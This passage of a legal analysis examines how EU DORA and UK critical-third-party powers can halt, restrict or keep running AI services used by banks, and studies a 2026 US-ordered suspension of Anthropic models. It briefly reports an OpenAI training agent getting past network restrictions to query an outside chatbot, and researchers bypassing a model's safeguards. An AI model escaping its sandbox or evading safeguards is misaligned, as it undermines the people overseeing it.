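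The legislators seem to have accepted some of this, since Recital 80 of DORA acknowledges that oversight depends largely on how well the provider and the Lead Overseer work together. A provider can also exploit the procedure by agreeing to everything and then doing the work slowly. Article 42(2) requires the Lead Overseer to publicly name a provider that gives no answer or an inadequate explanation, but not one that promised to comply and then fell behind.

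Most providers will probably comply anyway. The ESAs expect the risk of public disclosure to encourage providers to take recommendations seriously. The pressure starts well before disclosure, because the competent authorities inform banks of the risks as soon as there is a recommendation. Many customers may then ask the provider about the same issue, including some who are about to renew their contracts. A provider that the Lead Overseer will examine again the next year also has a reason to protect its credibility.

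The effect of this pressure depends on the cost of compliance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a provider earns €300 million a year from an AI service for European financial firms, and that a repair would cost €5 million. A six-month suspension across the sector would cost the provider €150 million. If it puts the chance of a suspension at 5%, the expected loss is €7.5 million and the repair is worth making. If it thinks banks depend on the service too heavily for the authorities to act, and puts the chance at 1%, the expected loss is €1.5 million, which is less than the repair would cost.

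Disclosure can make up the difference. If being named would cost the provider another €4 million in lost contracts, refusing would cost it €5.5 million in total, and it should make the repair even if it thinks a suspension is very unlikely. If the repair cost €50 million, the two threats together would not be enough. So the Lead Overseer can probably get better testing, longer notice of changes or access to an older version of a model. It would have much more trouble persuading a company to withdraw its most profitable model, and the company could use the procedure to keep selling it for months.

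Because recommendations are confidential, a provider can follow one without the public knowing. An authority that orders a suspension must notify the other authorities, but Article 42 does not require it to tell the public. The Lead Overseer normally has to publish refusals, but most of its successes would be missing from the public record.

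## Ordering a halt under UK law

UK regulators can order a technology company to stop a service, which the EU's Lead Overseer cannot do. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can each give a CTP a direction that can take effect the same day. But they can direct only designated companies, so they cannot direct an AI developer that merely supplies a CTP. They can also ban a CTP from serving financial firms, but only after a breach and if the ban will not threaten the financial system.

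### What a regulator can direct

Section 312N of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets a regulator direct a CTP to do or refrain from doing anything, if this appears to the regulator "necessary or expedient" for advancing one of its objectives. This test is easy to meet, because "expedient" means little more than useful. The regulator can act even if the CTP has broken no rule and nobody has yet been harmed.

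Each regulator has its own objectives. The FCA can use the power to protect consumers, the integrity of the financial system or competition. The PRA can use it to keep banks and insurers sound or to protect policyholders, and the Bank can use it only to protect financial stability. If an AI model gave thousands of people bad pension advice without endangering any financial firm, the FCA could direct a CTP to stop supplying it, but the Bank could not.

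A direction can set a method and a deadline, and it can last for a fixed period or until the regulator revokes it. These features suit it to a partial halt. For example, a regulator could order a cloud company to stop supplying the newest version of a model to UK banks by six o'clock and return them to the previous version for 72 hours while engineers looked for the fault. The order would fail if the company had already deleted the previous version.

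The power also covers the opposite case, in which a provider wants to withdraw a service and a regulator wants it to continue.

### How quickly a direction takes effect

Before giving a direction, a regulator must consult the other two. The Act makes no exception for emergencies, though a joint telephone call would presumably be enough in an urgent case. The regulator does not need the others' agreement, so the FCA could go ahead even if the PRA objected. When one respondent to the regulators' consultation pointed out that none of the three is the final arbiter, the regulators referred to the FCA and Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which covers how they coordinate.

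The regulator must then give the CTP a written notice that contains:

- the details of the direction;
- the reasons for it, and separate reasons for its timing;
- the period in which the CTP may make representations (its arguments against the direction);
- the CTP's right to take the matter to the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears appeals against financial regulators.

A regulator can give a direction because it is useful, but section 312O of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* allows the direction to take effect immediately or on a set date only if the regulator reasonably considers that timing necessary. Otherwise, the direction takes effect only when the matter is no longer open to review, which could take many months if the CTP went to the Tribunal.

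A CTP must obey an immediate direction before it can object. Suppose a regulator learns at nine in the morning that a model is showing bank customers other people's account details. It could consult the other two regulators by ten and order the cloud provider to stop the model by noon. If the provider showed the next day that only one version was leaking the details, the regulator could replace the order with a narrower one, but it would have to issue a new notice with fresh reasons and the same rights to object.

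Only the CTP can refer a direction to the Tribunal. A bank that lost an essential service would have to persuade the regulator to change the direction or ask an ordinary court to review it. Regulators would therefore be wise to ask a few large banks about the effects before ordering a halt, although the Act doesn't require them to.

### Protection from customers' claims

A provider that cuts off paying customers could face claims for breach of contract. But if a regulator gives the direction to resolve or reduce a threat to the stability or integrity of the UK financial system, the Act makes the CTP and its officers and staff immune from liability in damages for what they do, or fail to do, in accordance with it. The notice must state this purpose and explain the immunity.

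As an invented example, suppose UK banks pay a provider £90 million a year for an AI service, under contracts that cap its liability at one year's fees. A ten-day halt would cost the provider about £2.5 million in fees, and it might also face claims of up to £90 million. With immunity from those claims, it would risk only the lost fees and have far less reason to delay while its lawyers studied the contracts. Some contracts may already excuse a provider that is obeying a legal order, so the immunity would matter most where the contract is unclear.

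The immunity doesn't cover every direction. The Bank can give directions only for financial stability, so its orders to deal with a threat should normally be covered. An FCA direction that protected consumers from bad pension advice might not be, unless the advice also threatened the integrity of the financial system. Without immunity, the provider would still have to obey the direction, but its customers could sue it.

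The immunity also has two explicit exceptions. It does not protect anything done in bad faith, such as using a direction as an excuse to drop unprofitable customers, or conduct that breaches section 6(1) of the Human Rights Act 1998, which forbids public authorities to act incompatibly with certain human rights. The second exception will rarely matter to a cloud company, because section 6(1) binds only bodies that count as public authorities.

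The wording leaves some other risks with the provider:

- If a regulator orders a halt for UK banks and the provider shuts the service down for everyone because that is easier, it may be liable to its other customers.
- An American affiliate that runs the model is not itself the CTP, so the immunity may not cover it.
- A foreign court applying foreign law to a contract might not recognise the immunity.
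- Customers might still be able to claim refunds or end their contracts, since neither is obviously a claim for damages.

A careful provider would therefore want a direction to list exactly which customers, versions and companies it covered. The regulators and the provider could draft this wording in advance to avoid losing time in an emergency.

If a regulator revokes a direction, anything the provider has already done under it remains valid. A provider that stopped a model on Monday and restarted it on Thursday would keep its protection for the days in between.

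A halt could also put a CTP in breach of the regulators' rules, which require it to keep disruption to its most important services within a maximum tolerable level. The regulators can waive or modify a rule that would not achieve its purpose in a particular case. It would make sense to do so in the same letter as the direction.

### Banning a provider from serving finance

The regulators can also publish a disciplinary notice under section 312R. The notice can ban the CTP from supplying financial firms, ban firms from using its services, or both. It can also allow a service to continue subject to conditions, and it can treat different services or groups of firms differently.

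A regulator can use a notice only against a CTP that has broken a requirement of the regime, such as one of the regulators' rules or a direction. A regulator could therefore order a halt by direction, then use a notice if the CTP ignored it. The regulator must also be satisfied that action against the CTP is appropriate, is desirable for the regulator's objectives, and "will not threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system".

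The procedure for a ban is slower than for an urgent direction. The regulator must send a warning notice to the CTP and to the firms the ban would affect, followed by a decision notice. Both the CTP and the firms can take the matter to the Tribunal, so a ban affecting two hundred banks could produce many separate challenges.

A financial firm that breaches the ban is treated as having broken a requirement of the Act, which exposes it to the regulators' ordinary penalties, including fines. The joint policy statement from the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA confirms that the Act gives them no power to fine CTPs. The Act also excludes the usual right to sue for damages when someone breaks a regulator's rule.

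#### When a ban would do too much damage

The stability condition makes it hard to ban the most widely used services. The Treasury designates companies because disruption to their services could threaten stability or confidence. To ban one of those services, a regulator would have to be satisfied that stopping it would not threaten either.

This is not quite a contradiction. The Treasury considers what a failure *could* do, and failures usually come without warning, whereas a regulator can give banks months to find a replacement before a ban takes effect. The regulator may also want to ban a different service from the ones the Treasury worried about. But the condition would be very difficult to meet for an immediate ban on a service that most large banks depend on.

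Suppose twelve banks, with 40 million accounts between them, use one AI service to check customers' identities when they log in. The provider has clearly breached its duty to be open with the regulators by hiding a fault that lets some impostors through. Nine of the banks, with 8 million of the accounts, have tested a replacement, but the three that hold the other 32 million have not.

| Possible notice | Banks that stop at once | Accounts no longer exposed to the fault | Accounts whose owners can't log in |
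|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at all twelve banks | 12 | 40 million | 32 million |
| Ban only at the nine prepared banks | 9 | 8 million | None |
| Ban at the nine, with extra checks at the other three | 9 | 8 million, with less risk at the other 32 million | None |

A regulator could hardly be satisfied that locking the owners of 32 million accounts out of online banking would not damage confidence. The third notice would probably meet the condition. It would stop the service at three quarters of the banks but for only a fifth of the accounts, so most customers would still rely on the faulty checks while their banks prepared a replacement.

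A direction is the UK power to use for a blanket halt of a widely used service. The condition for a disciplinary notice concerns only the harm from the ban. A direction has no equivalent condition, and the Act allows the regulator to weigh the harm from a halt against the harm from leaving the service running. If impostors were emptying accounts so quickly that a lockout was the lesser harm, the regulator could direct the provider to stop the service at all twelve banks. It would still have to explain how this advanced its objectives, and the Bank in particular could not easily justify an order that left the financial system less stable.

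### Customers outside finance

Section 312N does not limit a direction to the services a CTP provides to financial firms. Under the same chapter, the regulators may make rules only in connection with those services, and a disciplinary notice can affect only those services. Because of this difference, a lawyer could reasonably argue that Parliament deliberately left the restriction out of the power of direction.

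The government describes the regime more narrowly. The notes to its press release of 10 July 2026 say that oversight applies "only to the systemic services provided to the financial sector", and not to the companies' wider operations. Systemic services are those whose failure could threaten the UK financial system. The FCA's page *Critical third parties* says, less restrictively, that oversight "prioritises" these services.

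A press release cannot change an Act, but a court would probably not ignore the purpose of the regime either. The objectives in section 312N concern finance, so an order to stop serving hospitals would need a convincing link to a financial risk. Two situations might provide one:

- A cloud company runs a single copy of a model for all its customers and cannot withdraw it from banks alone.
- Criminals are using the model to attack banks, so removing it from the banks would do nothing to stop the attacks.

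In the first situation, a regulator might be able to avoid a blanket halt by ordering the provider to block requests from banks. In the second, only a halt for other customers would help, and the Act's wording seems broad enough to allow it. The provider could object that a finance regulator should not decide whether hospitals and schools keep a model, and could ask the Tribunal to rule on the point, which no published decision has settled.

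The regulators would probably use such a broad order only temporarily, while the government found a better legal basis. They would know little about how the halt would affect health care or energy supply, and sections 312N and 312O do not require them to consult the authorities that would know.

The missing limit could also matter within finance. Most of the detailed rules apply only to services the Treasury has listed as systemic, but a direction could cover an AI service that is not on the list, provided the direction served one of the regulator's objectives. This may be one of the more useful features of the power, because banks can adopt a new model faster than officials can revise the list.

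### Companies established abroad

The Bank of England's web page *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* confirms that CTPs may be located outside the UK. Amazon's designated company is in Luxembourg, and Google's and Microsoft's are in Ireland.

Every CTP must give the regulators a UK address where they can deliver legal documents. The regulators first proposed that foreign companies appoint a legal representative in the UK. Respondents mostly welcomed this because it was milder than requiring a UK branch or subsidiary, but the regulators later adopted the simpler address requirement for all CTPs. The address lets the regulators quickly serve a direction on a foreign company, but they may still struggle to make the company comply.

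If a foreign CTP ignored a direction, the regulators could publicly censure it. They could probably also ask a UK court for an injunction, which would matter to any company with staff or property in the UK. Courts in Luxembourg, Ireland or the United States might be reluctant to enforce the injunction because it is essentially another country's regulatory order.

The regulators could instead ban UK financial firms from using the service. A ban would work wherever the provider was based, because the firms are in the UK and face penalties if they disobey. But it would have to meet the stability condition, so it would be hardest to use against a foreign provider that UK banks could not do without.

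Open defiance still seems unlikely. A large cloud company has many British customers besides banks, and most of them would disapprove if it kept a dangerous model running against a regulator's order. It also deals with the same regulators every year. A provider is more likely to agree to comply but claim that the required change is technically impossible or will take several weeks.

The company's internal structure could cause a further delay. A regulator can direct only the legal entity that the Treasury has designated. For example, the Treasury might designate an Irish subsidiary that signs the contracts, while the American parent runs the model. The regulator could then order the subsidiary to stop selling access to UK banks and to ask its parent for a wider shutdown, but it could not compel the parent to agree.

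An order to a company in Dublin or Luxembourg could also affect banks in the EU that use the same service. The UK regulators and the ESAs have a memorandum of understanding on sharing information and coordinating oversight. A regulator planning an immediate halt should at least warn the Lead Overseer, and could limit the order to UK customers if the provider could separate them from the others.

### AI developers that only supply a CTP

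A regulator cannot direct an AI company that has not been designated, but it can direct a CTP to stop offering that company's model. If all the banks concerned got the model from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle, directions to those four companies could cut off the banks' access.

This would not reach banks that bought the model directly from the developer, or software vendors that did so on a bank's behalf. It also would not repair the model, which perhaps only the developer can do. The regulator could order a cloud company to press the developer to repair it, but the developer could refuse unless its contract with the cloud company required it to help.

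The rules for CTPs help a little here. Their strictest supply-chain duties cover a CTP's dealings with "Key Nth Party providers", the suppliers essential to a systemic service. If an AI developer is one of these, the CTP has to manage the risk that the developer fails. Before anything goes wrong, a regulator could direct the CTP to negotiate a right to suspend the model or to keep an older version available.

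For direct sales, the regulators can use their ordinary powers over financial firms. They could tell a bank to stop using a faulty model, whoever supplied it. They would have to do this one bank at a time, and they would need to know which banks had the model. The new UK register will show this only in part.

### What the regulators have said about using these powers

Under the Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), a policy it shares with the PRA and the FCA, the regulators may use formal powers "at an early stage and not merely as a last resort". They will consider how much risk the CTP poses and whether it is likely to respond well without a formal order. They also warn CTPs not to treat their dealings with the regulators as a negotiation.

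The document's examples are fairly modest. The regulators might direct a CTP to fix a weakness that could cause harm, or to rehearse its response to an incident sooner than the rules require. The document does not discuss ordering a CTP to shut a service down. This suggests that in 2024 the regulators were thinking mainly about making services more reliable, though it does not restrict the power.

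The policy on discipline is more cautious. The FCA first consulted on taking enforcement action where "appropriate and proportionate", according to Linklaters' *FCA outlines its approach to enforcing critical third party regime*. Five respondents said that action against a CTP, especially a ban, could harm financial firms and their customers. The FCA accepted that firms might struggle to find another provider and promised to consider all relevant factors. Another respondent asked exactly when the FCA would impose conditions on a service, and it replied that it could not prescribe the circumstances in advance.

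The FCA's final policy, the *Critical Third Parties (Statement of Policy Relating to Disciplinary Measures) Instrument* (2024), took effect on 1 January 2025. The Bank of England's policy is the same in substance.

Public sources do not make clear whether the regulators have given any directions. The Bank's web page about the regime mentions none, but the Bank last updated it on 10 July 2026, three days before the first designations took effect. A direction might not appear there because the Act requires a regulator to notify the CTP but not the public. A regulator must publish a disciplinary notice, though.

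The regulators are unlikely to issue a disciplinary notice early on. New CTPs have three months to submit an interim self-assessment, and the regulators accept that a company may not be able to show full compliance by then. The first test of either power is more likely to come from an incident than from routine oversight.

### The EU and UK powers compared

UK regulators can order a critical provider to stop a service. EU authorities can't, and have to act through financial firms instead, which is slower but leaves the provider's other customers largely unaffected. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) describes the EU authorities as able to supervise critical providers directly, which is true of examinations but not of stopping a service.

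| | EU: recommendation | EU: suspension order under Article 42 | UK: direction | UK: disciplinary notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The CTPP | Individual financial firms | The CTP | The CTP, financial firms or both |
| Trigger | A weakness in the CTPP's risk management | A firm has not dealt with a risk identified in a recommendation | Action is necessary or expedient for a regulator's objectives | The CTP has broken a requirement |
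| Speed | Up to 3 months after an examination, then 60 days for the CTPP to answer | About 6½ to 8½ months after an inspection if everyone uses the full time | Immediate if the regulator reasonably considers that necessary | Warning notice first, then a decision notice |
| Main safeguards | CTPP can submit evidence of harm to customers outside finance | Last resort; authority considers continuity and gives firms time to adjust | Consultation with the other regulators, written reasons, Tribunal | Must not threaten stability or confidence; CTP and firms can go to the Tribunal |
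| Sanction for ignoring it | Public naming, and possible suspension orders to customers | Ordinary penalties for the firm | Public censure or a disciplinary notice, but no fine | Ordinary penalties for firms; public censure but no fine for the CTP |

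## Keeping a service running when its provider or another authority wants it stopped

Finance regulators have few ways to keep an AI service running once someone else has decided to stop it. UK regulators can order a CTP to continue a service, and DORA requires contracts that give banks time to leave a provider, but both tools work only if the provider is free to keep operating. In June 2026, a US government order led the AI developer Anthropic to cut off all customers' access to its newest models, and neither tool could have restored it.

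### When the provider decides

A provider may withdraw a model to replace it with a newer one or because the provider has found a dangerous fault. Banks can usually prepare for a replacement because developers tend to announce it in advance. A withdrawal for safety reasons might come without notice, since a public warning could lead criminals to exploit the fault before the model went offline.

Some safety pauses don't affect customers. In September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it operate other software, so a pause on both could cover a bank's refund agent. The Associated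 Press, however, described the measure as a pause in training, which would not interrupt a bank's use of a finished model. It could still delay a repair the bank was waiting for if that repair needed more training.

Neither the ESAs nor the UK Treasury has designated OpenAI, so no finance regulator could have ordered it to keep serving banks if the pause had affected them. If a bank bought an OpenAI model through Microsoft, the UK regulators could direct Microsoft's designated company to keep offering the model, provided Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI allowed this. The EU's Lead Overseer could only have recommended precautions beforehand, such as a longer notice period.

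Even a regulator with the necessary power should hesitate to make a provider run a model that the provider considers unsafe. The provider probably knows more about the fault than anyone else, and the regulator would share the blame for any harm. A narrower order would be easier to defend, such as requiring the provider to keep the previous version available to banks for a month, or to keep the current one running with its ability to act unsupervised turned off.

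### When another regulator decides

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, and can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer therefore has much more reason to comply than a provider that receives a recommendation under DORA.

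Before restricting a model, the Commission's AI Office would normally consult a board of representatives from the member states and then evaluate the model. It can also open a dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead of imposing a restriction. The developer should normally have at least ten working days to respond before a restriction, but the Commission can shorten or skip this period in an urgent case.

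The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently from finance regulators. Under the Act it means large-scale harm that the most capable models could do to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A model could therefore pose a systemic risk without threatening any bank, and restricting the model to address that risk could create a systemic risk in the financial sense.

The Act doesn't require the Commission to consult the ESAs or the European Central Bank before restricting a model. Financial supervisors help enforce the Act's rules on high-risk systems that banks use, such as those for credit scoring, but this doesn't give them a say over the underlying general-purpose model. They would have to rely on less formal channels. The AI board can invite other authorities to its meetings, and the Commission sends an observer to DORA's Oversight Forum, so officials on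 both sides could at least learn whom to contact.

Data protection authorities can also stop an AI service, sometimes faster. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. In March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order covered only that data, but OpenAI chose to comply by blocking ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

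An authority can also address an order to the bank. If it banned a bank from sending customers' payment details to a model, the bank could no longer use the model to screen payments for fraud, but could still use it to write software.

Neither the GDPR nor the UK's version requires data protection authorities to consult finance regulators before issuing such an order. In the UK, the two do have some contact. Officials from the data protection regulator observed a June 2026 meeting of a group of industry and academic experts that advises on AI in finance, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

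EU authorities must act proportionately, so evidence that a ban would stop card payments might persuade them to narrow or delay it. A finance regulator could supply this evidence, but only if it heard about the ban in time.

### When a foreign government decides

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend against cyberattacks. That Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own staff. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time (10:21 pm in London) and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After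 Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

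In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish the nationality of AI users. Such controls might have spared American customers the suspension, but they would have done little for a bank in Frankfurt or London, where most staff are foreign nationals under US law. It is also unclear whose nationality would count when a bank's fraud software sends requests with no person involved.

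The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the halt was justified, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem and the government's reasons are known mainly through Anthropic's account.

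The controls lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, starting with customers on its own platform. It promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible", so a bank that had bought the model from a cloud provider could have waited longer.

The restored model also behaved slightly differently, because Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding work and sent them to an older model. A bank that had tested Fable 5 on its own software before the halt would have needed to repeat some of those tests.

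#### The effect on banks

Financial firms seem to have escaped serious harm, mainly because Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the order came. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) judged that the immediate economic effect in Europe would be limited, since probably no European company had yet built its whole business around either model. Banks that used Anthropic's older models could keep using them. The damage could have been much greater if the order had come a year after the launch, when some banks might have built Fable 5 into fraud screening.

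Many European banks were still waiting for access to an earlier version of Mythos in May, as Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reports. British banks wanted it to check their systems for weaknesses. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said on 29 May that Anthropic was willing to provide it on a trial basis but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", as quoted in CNA's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. An order that kept foreign users from Mythos 5 thus prolonged banks' existing lack of access rather than interrupting a service they relied on.

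#### How European governments responded

The UK government sought an exemption from the June order. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, reported that White House officials had signalled "zero chance" of one, and Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reported that Washington then refused. If an allied government could not get an exemption, a finance regulator asking on behalf of a few banks would probably have done no better.

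A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, worried about scientists who had begun using the models and called the cut-off a "kill switch", according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026).

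European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5, and proposed securing access through contracts, data centre investment and credible trade threats. Röttger's approach could work sooner, but it depends on the US government valuing European investment or trade more than whatever security concern prompted the order.

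A bank could reduce its own exposure by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. A foreign government could block later versions but could not switch off the bank's copy. This choice would also make any future blanket halt harder to carry out, because the model's developer could not withdraw a dangerous version from the bank and the safety authorities would have to find each copy.

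#### Sanctions on a single customer

Unlike an export control, which restricts one technology for many customers, sanctions can cut a single customer off from many technologies. In November 2018, soon after the United States reimposed sanctions on Bank Melli Iran, Telekom Deutschland terminated the telephone and internet contracts of the bank's German branch. Telekom Deutschland's parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half of its revenue in the United States at the time and is now one of the EU's designated providers.

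An EU law called the blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain US sanctions, including those on Iran. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a court could annul a contract termination that broke this law, but would have to consider whether annulment would harm the company disproportionately, given what it might lose in the United States. So even a law written to resist foreign sanctions does not guarantee that a provider must keep serving a bank.

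The statute would not have helped in June 2026, because it covers only the foreign laws on its list and binds companies and residents of the EU, not a developer in California. The Commission can add laws to the list, but if it added US export controls on AI, a European cloud company selling American models would have to breach either those controls or the statute.

### Ordering a provider to carry on

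UK regulators can direct a CTP to take an action as well as to stop one, so they could order it to keep providing a service. Such an order would work best when the provider wants to withdraw the service for commercial reasons. If a cloud company planned to drop an unprofitable fraud-screening model in two weeks, a regulator could order it to continue for six months while banks found a replacement. The company might lose money but would not have to break any other law.

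A direction is much weaker against a provider that has a legal duty to stop. The immunity in *Power of direction* covers only claims for damages, so it does not protect a company or its managers from US prosecution for breaking export controls, or from a data protection authority's fine. UK courts would probably not read a general power to give directions as permission to break other UK laws. A provider under conflicting orders would have to choose which one to disobey, and the UK regulators cannot fine a CTP.

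The FCA and the Bank had no CTPs to direct in June because they began overseeing the first four on 13 July. If the regime had started earlier and a regulator had told Amazon's designated company in Luxembourg to keep supplying Fable 5 to British banks, the company would still have needed the model from its American developer, which was under orders to withhold it. Amazon's American affiliates would also have risked breaking US law if they ran the model. The direction might have been valid in the UK without restoring the service to any bank.

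The regulator would have done better with a direction that did not contradict the American order. It could have told the cloud companies to move banks to one of Anthropic's unaffected models, or to a rival's, and to reserve enough computing capacity for them. It could also have required the companies to preserve the banks' settings and records of unfinished work. These steps would have reduced the disruption without requiring anyone to supply the forbidden model.

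Reserving cloud capacity for banks would leave less for the thousands of other customers moving to the same alternatives, so a hospital might wait longer for a replacement. Finance regulators have no particular expertise in ranking banks against other users, so they would need to agree with the government in advance which uses come first.

### Time to leave under the contract

DORA instead requires banks to secure time in advance for leaving a provider. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include an exit strategy with a "mandatory adequate transition period". The provider must continue the service during this period so that the bank can move to another provider or bring the work in-house. DORA does not set the length of this period, which should reflect how complex the service is.

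Contracts for these services must also require the provider to notify the bank of developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver them. All ICT contracts must set minimum notice periods for termination and let the bank recover its data if the provider fails or the contract ends. With an AI service, recovering data may be easier than switching providers, because the instructions and tests a bank has written for one model may work poorly with another.

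The transition period binds only the company that signed the contract with the bank. Suppose a fraud-screening vendor promises a bank six months of continued service, but the developer of the underlying model can withdraw it after 60 days. If the developer does so, the vendor must find another model within those 60 days to keep its promise. If it fails, the bank may have a claim for compensation but will have no fraud screening for the last four months. A bank can avoid this by asking the vendor how much notice it gets from the developer, and by not relying on a longer transition period than that.

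A transition period also fails if the law forbids the provider to continue the service. Many contracts excuse a provider from obligations it cannot lawfully perform, sometimes under a force majeure clause, which covers events outside its control. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advises lawyers to reconsider those clauses and those on export controls, suspension and termination, especially for access to the most capable models. Better drafting could settle who pays for a halt and whether the bank can leave immediately, but it could not oblige an American company to defy its own government.

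Contracts would therefore help most when a provider itself decides to stop a service, and less when a regulator or a foreign government orders it to. They could still help in those cases by requiring the provider to keep a substitute ready. For example, a contract might name an older model that the bank has already tested and require the provider to switch to it within a day. This would have worked in June, when Anthropic's older models remained available, but it would fail if an authority halted everything the company sold.

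The Commission published the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. The proposal aims to ensure that foreign governments do not control the EU's access to strategically important AI, according to Solicitors Journal. Legislators would still have to adopt it, and new data centres and models would take years to build, so banks cannot rely on it for their current plans.

### When one UK regulator wants to restrain another

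Two finance regulators could also disagree over whether to put safety or continuity first. The FCA might want to stop a model that gives customers harmful advice, while the PRA fears that several banks cannot operate without it. Section 3I of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the PRA order the FCA not to use a power, or not to use it in a particular way.

The PRA can do this only if the FCA proposes to use its regulatory or insolvency powers over firms that the PRA authorises, mainly banks and insurers. The PRA must also believe that the FCA's action may have at least one of these effects:

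- threatening the stability of the UK financial system;
- causing a PRA-authorised firm to fail in a way that would harm the system;
- threatening the continuity of core services, such as deposit accounts and payments.

It must also believe its order is necessary to avoid that result. The FCA need not comply if it thinks that doing so would be incompatible with an international obligation of the UK.

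In section 3I, the FCA's "regulatory powers" are mainly its powers to regulate authorised firms. The version in force in July 2024 does not mention critical third parties (CTPs), although Parliament had created the regime for them the year before. Designation as a CTP does not make a company an authorised firm, so the PRA probably cannot use section 3I to block an FCA direction to a cloud company, even if the direction would leave banks unable to process payments.

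| Proposed halt | Can the PRA use section 3I? |
|---|---|
| The FCA tells a bank to stop using an AI model | Yes, if the PRA expects one of the listed effects and considers its order necessary |
| The FCA tells a firm that the PRA does not authorise to stop using the model | No |
| The FCA directs a cloud company to stop supplying the model | Probably not |
| The FCA uses a disciplinary notice to ban banks from using a CTP's service | Uncertain, because the notice would bind banks but the power comes from the CTP regime |
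| The Bank of England directs a cloud company to stop | No |
| A data protection authority, a foreign government or the provider stops the model | No |

Oddly, the PRA can therefore block an order to one important bank but apparently not an order to a provider that serves fifty. The FCA would have to consult the PRA before giving the provider a direction, and it is unlikely to ignore a warning that payments would stop. If it went ahead anyway, the PRA could not overrule it under this section. Parliament could fix this by adding the CTP powers to the definition, but that would also let the PRA delay an urgent halt.

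### Safety and continuity in conflict

Safety authorities can make a strong case for halting a dangerous model first and consulting afterwards. Criminals could use the model to attack thousands of organisations within hours, and each additional body that hears about a planned halt makes a leak more likely. While a bank can process payments delayed by a halt the next day, it cannot recover customers' details once criminals have published them.

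Finance officials accept part of this. In a July letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Bailey (2026) wrote that "some level of restricted access is an important component of managing the risks" from the most capable models. By the end of August, he was warning that many jurisdictions lacked protocols for managing how developers build, release and deploy such models (The National, 2026). His deputy, Sarah Breeden, asked in *Agents of change* (2026) whether markets need kill switches to stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Anthropic objected to the June order but argued that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process.

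Finance regulators can object that a sudden halt may hurt the people it is meant to protect. Breeden wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than they have so far. According to the Bank of England minutes, members of the AI consortium warned that trouble could spread within minutes of a provider's outage, and a survey within their professional network suggested that firms have limited alternatives to their AI providers. These are the members' views, not official policy, but some members work at large banks and would have to deal with such an outage.

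A halt can also weaken a bank's defences. Banks use advanced models to find and repair flaws in their own software, so an order meant to keep a model from attackers may also take it from defenders. Attackers might switch to a rival model. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could reproduce the exploit that contributed to the June order. If that is right, the halt deprived legitimate users of a useful tool while doing very little to hinder criminals.

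Much of the disagreement is about how likely the danger is and how long banks need to prepare. Suppose, with invented figures, that banks need three days to replace a model, and that stopping it without notice costs them and their customers €20 million a day until they do. Three days' notice would then save €60 million. If there is a 2% chance each day that criminals use the model for an attack costing €2 billion, waiting three days adds an expected loss of about €120 million, so the authority should halt the model at once. If the daily chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is about €30 million, so the authority should give notice.

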